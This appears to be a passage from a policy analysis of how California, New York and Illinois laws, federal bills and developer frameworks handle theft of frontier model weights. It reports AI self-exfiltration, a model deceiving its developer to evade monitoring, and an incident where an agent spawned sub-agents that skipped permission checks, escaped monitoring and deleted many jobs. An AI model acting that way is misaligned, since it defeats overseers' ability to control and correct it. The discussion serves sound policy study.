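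The laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The duty to describe weight security applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company that trains a dangerous model with less computing falls outside all three laws, however easy the model's weights are to steal. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 2027 and every year after.

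The three enacted texts share much of their wording. They are available as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer describe how it secures unreleased weights? | Yes, how it "approaches" this | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, how it "approaches" this, from 2028 |
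| Must it assess misuse after a theft? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Must it assess misuse after someone else modifies the model? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| When is theft reportable? | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
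| Must an outsider check the security? | No | No | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |

None of the laws defines "unreleased" weights. The term is better read as covering any weights the developer has not given out, including those of a model it serves to customers. The laws use "deploy" for making a model available, and legislators did not use that word here. A developer could still argue that "unreleased" covers only models it has not launched, in which case it could leave the weights of Mythos 5.1 out of its description.

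### Describing security and assessing its failure

All three states require developers to publish a security plan explaining how they try to prevent theft of the weights. None expressly requires developers to assess risk as if that plan had failed, which would mean estimating what a thief could do with the weights.

The state laws would require the imagined developer from the discussion of the EU Code to describe its weight security in its "frontier AI framework", the document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. When it released the model, the developer would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. In that summary, it could report the 0.1% risk from its public service without calculating the 5% risk from a freely available, unprotected model.

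The duty to publish a plan still constrains developers, because they must follow their plans. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the developer's own plan. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company promised that two people must approve any copying of the weights, then dropped the rule because it slowed down research, the state could fine the company even if nobody had stolen anything.

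But the developer decides what to promise, and the laws set no minimum such as SL3. A precise plan is easier to break than a vague one, so the fines may encourage developers to be vague. New York partly counteracts this by requiring them to describe the practices "in detail". In all three states, developers may redact the published version to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

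The laws arguably cover theft indirectly. They define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Stored weights are dangerous mainly because someone might take them, so the word "storage" would add little if theft did not count. The definition also doesn't require the person who gets the help to be a customer.

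This is a good argument that theft is part of the risk the developer has to manage, but it doesn't show that the developer has to test a theft scenario. The developer has to describe how it assesses whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies mitigations. It does not have to measure those capabilities in a helpful-only version, retrain the model as an attacker would, or state how likely theft is. It could also conclude that its security makes the risk from theft immaterial, which would amount to a proof-of-security rule whose standard the developer sets.

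The definition also leaves out some of what a thief might do. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and its hackers directed every attack, the definition would probably not cover the damage. Help with a biological weapon counts whether or not a person supervises the model.

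The state laws are stricter than the EU Code in one respect. They let developers ignore the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore discount instructions because they are in a textbook, but not just because an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the same answer. The EU Code exempts a closed model from its weight-security commitment once a more capable open model is available.

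The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This might discourage a company from calling its overall risk low without mentioning that it had left out theft of the weights, particularly if its own security staff expected a state's attempt to steal them to succeed. Courts will have to decide how far the prohibition goes, but a company that openly stated its assumption about theft would face little legal risk from it.

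### When a theft becomes reportable

The California, New York and Illinois laws all count "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" as a critical safety incident, but only if it results in death or injury. If hackers copied the weights of a model that could help novices make a known pathogen, and the company found out before anyone was hurt, it would not have to tell any of the three states. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have five days to report the same theft.

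If somebody later used the stolen copy to hurt people, the theft would become reportable, but the developer would have to connect the injuries to its model without any logs of how the thief used it. Each law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't help here because it applies only to incidents that already count as critical safety incidents.

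A developer might have to report a model's own escape sooner than a theft of its weights. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model evaded monitoring this way and copied itself to an outside server, the developer might have to report it within days, but it would not have to report a spy who copied the same file.

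New York originally planned to treat theft more strictly. Before its 2026 amendment, the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counted theft or escape of the weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a model with dangerous biological knowledge would probably have met that condition immediately. The amendment replaced this definition with California's. New York's new AI office may still adopt further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, and it could try to use that power to learn of thefts before anyone is injured.

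In California, an employee might report a theft that the company does not disclose. SB 53 protects staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. For this purpose, the law defines incidents more broadly, to include thefts that lead to property damage. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

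The EU Code does not cover models that a company uses only internally, but the states get some information about them. Large developers must send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Such an assessment should include the risk that a model gets around oversight, but arguably not the risk of theft by an outsider, because that risk comes from storing the model rather than using it.

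### What an auditor could examine in Illinois

The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits.

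Illinois kept its requirement for independent audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work.

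To audit weight security, the auditor would start from the unredacted framework, which the company must provide along with all other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If the framework limits access to the weights to 50 people, the auditor can ask for the list of accounts and the access logs. If it requires a red-team exercise every year, the auditor can ask for the reports and check whether the company made the repairs it promised. The December 2026 reviewers reportedly lacked this inside access.

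The auditor could also check the full risk assessment to see whether the developer had considered theft of the weights. If the framework promised a theft scenario and the assessment omitted it, that would be a deviation for the auditor to describe and explain. If the framework never mentioned one, leaving it out of the assessment would not breach the law, although the auditor could still recommend including it.

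The audit therefore tests whether the company keeps its promises, and a company that promised little can pass with weak security. The law gives the auditor access to materials but no express right to attack the company's systems, so the audit might not include a penetration test. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the law doesn't mention experts in computer security. An auditor who is expert in dangerous-capability tests may be a poor judge of security measures such as data diodes.

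The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits make sense for weight security because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. The auditor then writes a report that says whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can ask for access to the report, but the company may withhold cybersecurity details from that version too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows how well the weights are protected.

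### What California's vetoed bill would have required

California came closer to requiring an assessment of stolen models in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Under an early version of the bill, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have made it count as safe. This resembles a requirement to assume that the weights could be stolen, at least for measuring what a model can do.

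By July 2024, the bill instead required a safety and security protocol. According to the law firm Foley (2024), the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included modified copies, and someone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of computing had no developer duties under the bill. The original developer therefore had to consider what others might turn its model into for less than that amount. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss had a seven-figure computing budget, which would have been below the limit.

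| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Put protections in place before training, in proportion to the risk | Describe the protections and follow the description |
| Modified copies | The safety protocol must cover derivatives | No express duty to consider copies that others modify |
| Theft as an incident | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | If it results in death or injury |
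| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside check | Yearly, by a third-party auditor | None required |
| Unredacted plan | Open to the attorney general | Kept by the developer for five years |

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the security duty in SB 1047 covered unauthorised access and "unsafe post-training alterations". Like NIST's guidance, the duty applied before the weights existed. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined an incident to include "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights of a model or a derivative. Developers would have had to report a serious theft to the state within three days. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the attorney general could also have read the full protocol, including any parts on security that the developer withheld from the public.

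The bill still didn't require developers to assume that their weights could be stolen. Under its "reasonable assurance" standard, a developer could have argued that nobody would make a dangerous derivative because nobody could get the weights. The duty to report incidents with derivatives also covered only derivatives the developer controlled. A developer would therefore have had to report the theft of its weights, but not later incidents with a copy the thief had retrained.

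After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report formed the basis for SB 53. A California Legislature analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. SB 53 kept the written plan, including its section on weight security, and kept theft on the list of incidents. It dropped the duty to provide assurance about derivatives, the part of the earlier bill that would most directly have made a developer consider a model without its safeguards.

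### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the state duties on weight security could remain.

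The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that this version provided for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared. Audits and incident reports could reveal weak security or a theft, but only if they cover the weights, and California's definition of an incident shows how much such details matter.

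Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval system could use any of the three rules for counting theft, but refusing approval would not by itself protect the weights from theft.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If their task includes weight security, these evaluators could learn far more about it than someone who reads a published framework. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That provision might cover a model that escapes and breaks into another company. It fits less well when a thief uses a stolen copy for an attack, because the thief intended the attack.

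### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more critically, as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

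The accord now has deadlines. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Limits on who can copy a model's weights are an obvious candidate for those standards. If they are included, auditors could be checking weight security at the largest American developers almost a year before the Illinois audits begin, though a company that failed would have broken its promise without breaking the law.

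## How developers count theft in their own assessments

American state laws mostly hold AI developers to promises they write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise better weight security as their models become more dangerous. None of them has adopted a rule that risk assessments of its closed models must assume the weights could be stolen. They differ in which attackers they try to stop and in how openly they discuss the ones they don't.

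### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its models every three to six months. The second, from 14 August 2026, describes the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, an appendix explains that the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new chains of zero-day attacks. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure enough to stop such insiders and hackers.

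The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), excluded much the same attackers, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions counts as sophisticated, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the employees who could most easily take the weights.

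Some of the ten controls Anthropic lists would still hinder such an engineer. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data slow down copying. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, because the August report redacts caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six.

Anthropic rated all four of the risks it assessed as low: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. It was less confident than before about automated research, and noted substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to low, including for February, because its biological classifiers did not cover contractors for eleven months.

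In this scheme, theft is one way the four risks could come about rather than a separate risk, and weight security is one of the mitigations behind the ratings. Neither rud.is nor Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, mentions an estimate of how likely a state is to steal the weights, or a separate rating for the risk if a state did steal them.

This makes it hard to interpret "out of scope". Anthropic might mean that theft by a state would add little to the risks it assesses, in which case the theft would hardly affect a rating of low. Or it might mean that it cannot prevent such a theft, which would be a reason to assume a high chance of theft in the assessment, and the rating could then be too low. The February report supports the second meaning, since it says that stopping these attackers requires investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

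A range for the chance of theft would be no more speculative than other estimates Anthropic has published. For novel biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. It treats an overall risk of 2% per decade as the high end. Mowshowitz considers several of these figures too low, and he can dispute them because Anthropic published them.

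According to rud.is, the August report also gives three reasons why theft will become harder to prevent. First, the company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Second, models improve faster than defences. Third, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes legitimate routes to its models, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder. If the third reason is right, better safeguards on the service reduce ordinary misuse but may raise the chance of theft.

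### Models that only the company uses

The August report also revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because the public cannot use Model 2, filters on public use are irrelevant, and outsiders could misuse the model mainly by stealing it. Mowshowitz thinks such a theft would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still protects Model 2's weights only at the ASL-3 level (AI Safety Level 3, the stronger of Anthropic's two current sets of safeguards).

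Anthropic does explicitly analyse one theft scenario, self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights out of the company's control. The report lists this among eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that monitoring would probably catch an attempt and that the company could then limit the harm. Mowshowitz accepts neither claim and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

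An incident in the same report shows how the monitoring can fail. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also outside the monitoring. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

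### How Anthropic's policy changed

The risk reports implement Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company decides what protection its models need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that in the policy's first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

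Anthropic's October 2024 revision specified which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. A revision that month excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote, but it meant the standard no longer covered some of the most likely thieves. The company also first put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025.

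According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people might get a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought that the few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate some AI research, it worried that the model might commit sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

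In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July 2026 version has four capability thresholds, and theft appears in the recommendations for three of them.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
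| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through its products "or via theft of model weights". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Of the statements in these company documents, this is the closest to an expected-risk rule, because a single test covers both misuse of the service and misuse after a theft.

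The test concerns who causes the harm, regardless of who steals the weights. If a state stole the model and the copy leaked to a terrorist group, the theft would have made a small team more dangerous. To complete the argument it recommends, Anthropic therefore has to consider theft by states, even though its security standard excludes them.

Anthropic does not have to stop developing or deploying models just because its security falls short of the recommendations. It promises to delay only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic either has a clear lead over its competitors or has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a good case that they have contained the risk. Otherwise, it must assess the remaining risk in its reports and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose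 similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments, and pointed out that the company could always revise such commitments. This is true, but publicly revising a promise is more embarrassing than missing a goal the company never called binding.

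As of October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. Its models might therefore reach the threshold for which it recommends SL4 months before the deadline, and the planned improvements may not amount to SL4. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

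### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in either of the first two fields needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls that meet the company's High standard. As in the EU Code, meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other.

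OpenAI's framework requires the company to show that its security meets a standard, but the company writes that standard and checks its own compliance. The framework describes controls OpenAI should have, such as restricted access and outside audits, but does not tie the High standard to a RAND security level. It also does not require OpenAI to estimate the harm after a theft and add it to the harm from ordinary use.

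For the Critical level, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient, although outside reviewers placed the company's security at or just below SL3.

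The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches security to capability more explicitly. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Outsiders can compare these levels with RAND's benchmarks more easily than they can compare OpenAI's High standard.

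Google's framework sets a low security level, SL2, for weapons and hacking. SL2 does not cover insiders or well-organised criminal groups, whereas the EU Code, which Google has signed, requires a Security Goal that covers both. Google also warns in the framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Like OpenAI's framework, Google's aims to prevent theft but does not require an estimate of the harm if prevention fails.

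Two other companies' policies from 2025 are even looser. xAI's risk management framework aims to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its model, but doesn't extend that aim to states. Meta's framework calls for stopping development of a model that reaches its critical risk level and protecting it against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could comply with weak security if better security cost too much.

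METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Weight security was one of the common elements, along with capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The comparison is almost two years old, and Anthropic, one of the companies that introduced conditions for halting development, has since weakened its own in a rewrite of its policy.

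### The case for leaving states out

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set separate standards for deployment and security. The security standard did not cover theft by state programmes because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programmes' ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps novices, and novices can't break into a leading AI company.

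For known biological weapons, this argument holds up fairly well even if a state's copy might leak. The imagined developer from the discussion of the EU Code has a limit of 0.3% and a yearly risk of 0.1% from its public service, which would be 5% from a freely available model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state steals the weights in a given year, and a 5% chance that its copy then leaks. Theft by the state would add 10% × 5% × 5% = 0.025% to the yearly risk. The total would reach the limit only if the chance of a leak were 40%.

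But the numbers are invented, and a state could also give a copy to an armed group it supports. The calculation still shows that a developer can exclude states only if it believes they rarely lose or share what they steal. Anthropic could state this assumption in a sentence, and experts on intelligence agencies could then dispute it.

The argument is much weaker for hacking, where states could use a stolen model immediately. Yet rud.is points out that offensive hacking is not one of the four risks in Anthropic's policy, although it influenced more of the August report than any other subject. No threshold in the policy ties weight security to a model's hacking ability. Theft by a state can look fairly harmless in the assessment partly because the assessment leaves out hacking, the most obvious harm a state would do.

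Excluding states is even harder to justify for automated research, because Anthropic treats states as a danger there. Mowshowitz quotes the August report's concern that an authoritarian government might build a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turn it into a military advantage. Anthropic therefore recommends that, at this threshold, developers show that even users backed by top-tier states could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. So the company's reason for excluding states no longer applies once its models can automate research, which it thinks could happen within months.

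Some states also have much to gain from help with weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its 2026 policy replaced this with a threshold about novel weapons and well-resourced teams. A government without a strong biology programme may be poor at making weapons but still able to hire hackers good enough to steal a model.

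### Insiders and loss of control

The claim that states are not the likely misusers doesn't justify excluding insiders. An angry or ideologically motivated employee might publish the weights, which would make them available to the novices whom the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic justifies the exclusion by arguing that few employees could do this.

A small number of people can still add a lot to the risk. Suppose 200 employees of the imagined developer have enough access, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of taking the weights and publishing them. The chance that at least one does so is about 2%. With a 5% chance of a major attack after publication, this adds 0.1%, as much as the risk from the public service. The developer would still be within its limit, but an assessment that left out theft would have missed half the risk. If two employees have to act together, the chance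 may be far lower, so a developer with strong internal controls should be able to argue for a smaller figure.

People outside the company can also gain access that nobody intended them to have. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but didn't get any weights, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on the day it learned of it.

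Loss of control is harder to fit into this calculation, because the state that stole the model might not intend any harm. Anthropic's rating for misaligned AI depends partly on its own monitoring, code reviews and sandboxes, which a thief's copy would lack. If the thief retrained the model carelessly or gave it sensitive government work, a tendency that Anthropic had kept in check could cause damage. Two of the eight paths to catastrophe in the August report concern other AI developers and major governments, so Anthropic already takes the possibility of an accident in such places seriously. The report's argument that the model is probably not misaligned would still apply to a stolen copy until the thief changed it.

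### What developers say in reply

Anthropic argued in 2025 that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft, and that argument still has some merit. In October, it reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempts to get past its biological classifiers in all 24 comparisons, within two days each. Jailbreaks are evidently still possible, but the company can use such a system to find and fix weaknesses in its filters, which leaves theft as a larger share of the remaining risk.

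More broadly, Anthropic replies that no company can make its security state-proof on its own without falling behind. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Google DeepMind raises a similar concern when it warns that its own measures may depend on other developers. Strong security at one company also does little good if a state can steal a comparable model from another.

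Anthropic recommends reducing the problem partly through agreements between developers. Security would have to stop only the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. This could save companies money because they would have fewer potential thieves to guard against. But the approach depends on the regime detecting members who cheat, and a stolen model is easy to hide.

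Anthropic now has some evidence of how burdensome strong security would be. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much the security would slow its staff down. It said it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not yet built matching physical security, so the prototypes don't show the burden of full protection against a state.

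Even if state-proof security is prohibitively expensive, that is a reason to continue without it, not to leave theft by states out of the risk estimate. Estimating the risk costs very little compared with isolating a data centre. Anthropic's own policy supports the same conclusion, because in it the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to what its competitors' models already do. A company could therefore report a low risk if its security holds, a higher one if a state steals the weights, and its reasons for going ahead anyway.

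A developer might fear that publishing its estimate of the chance of theft would encourage thieves or reveal where its defences are weak. In that case, it could give the estimate only to outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers to read the risk report with almost no redactions and then publish their opinion of its reasoning. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, but according to Mowshowitz it did not request one for the August report.
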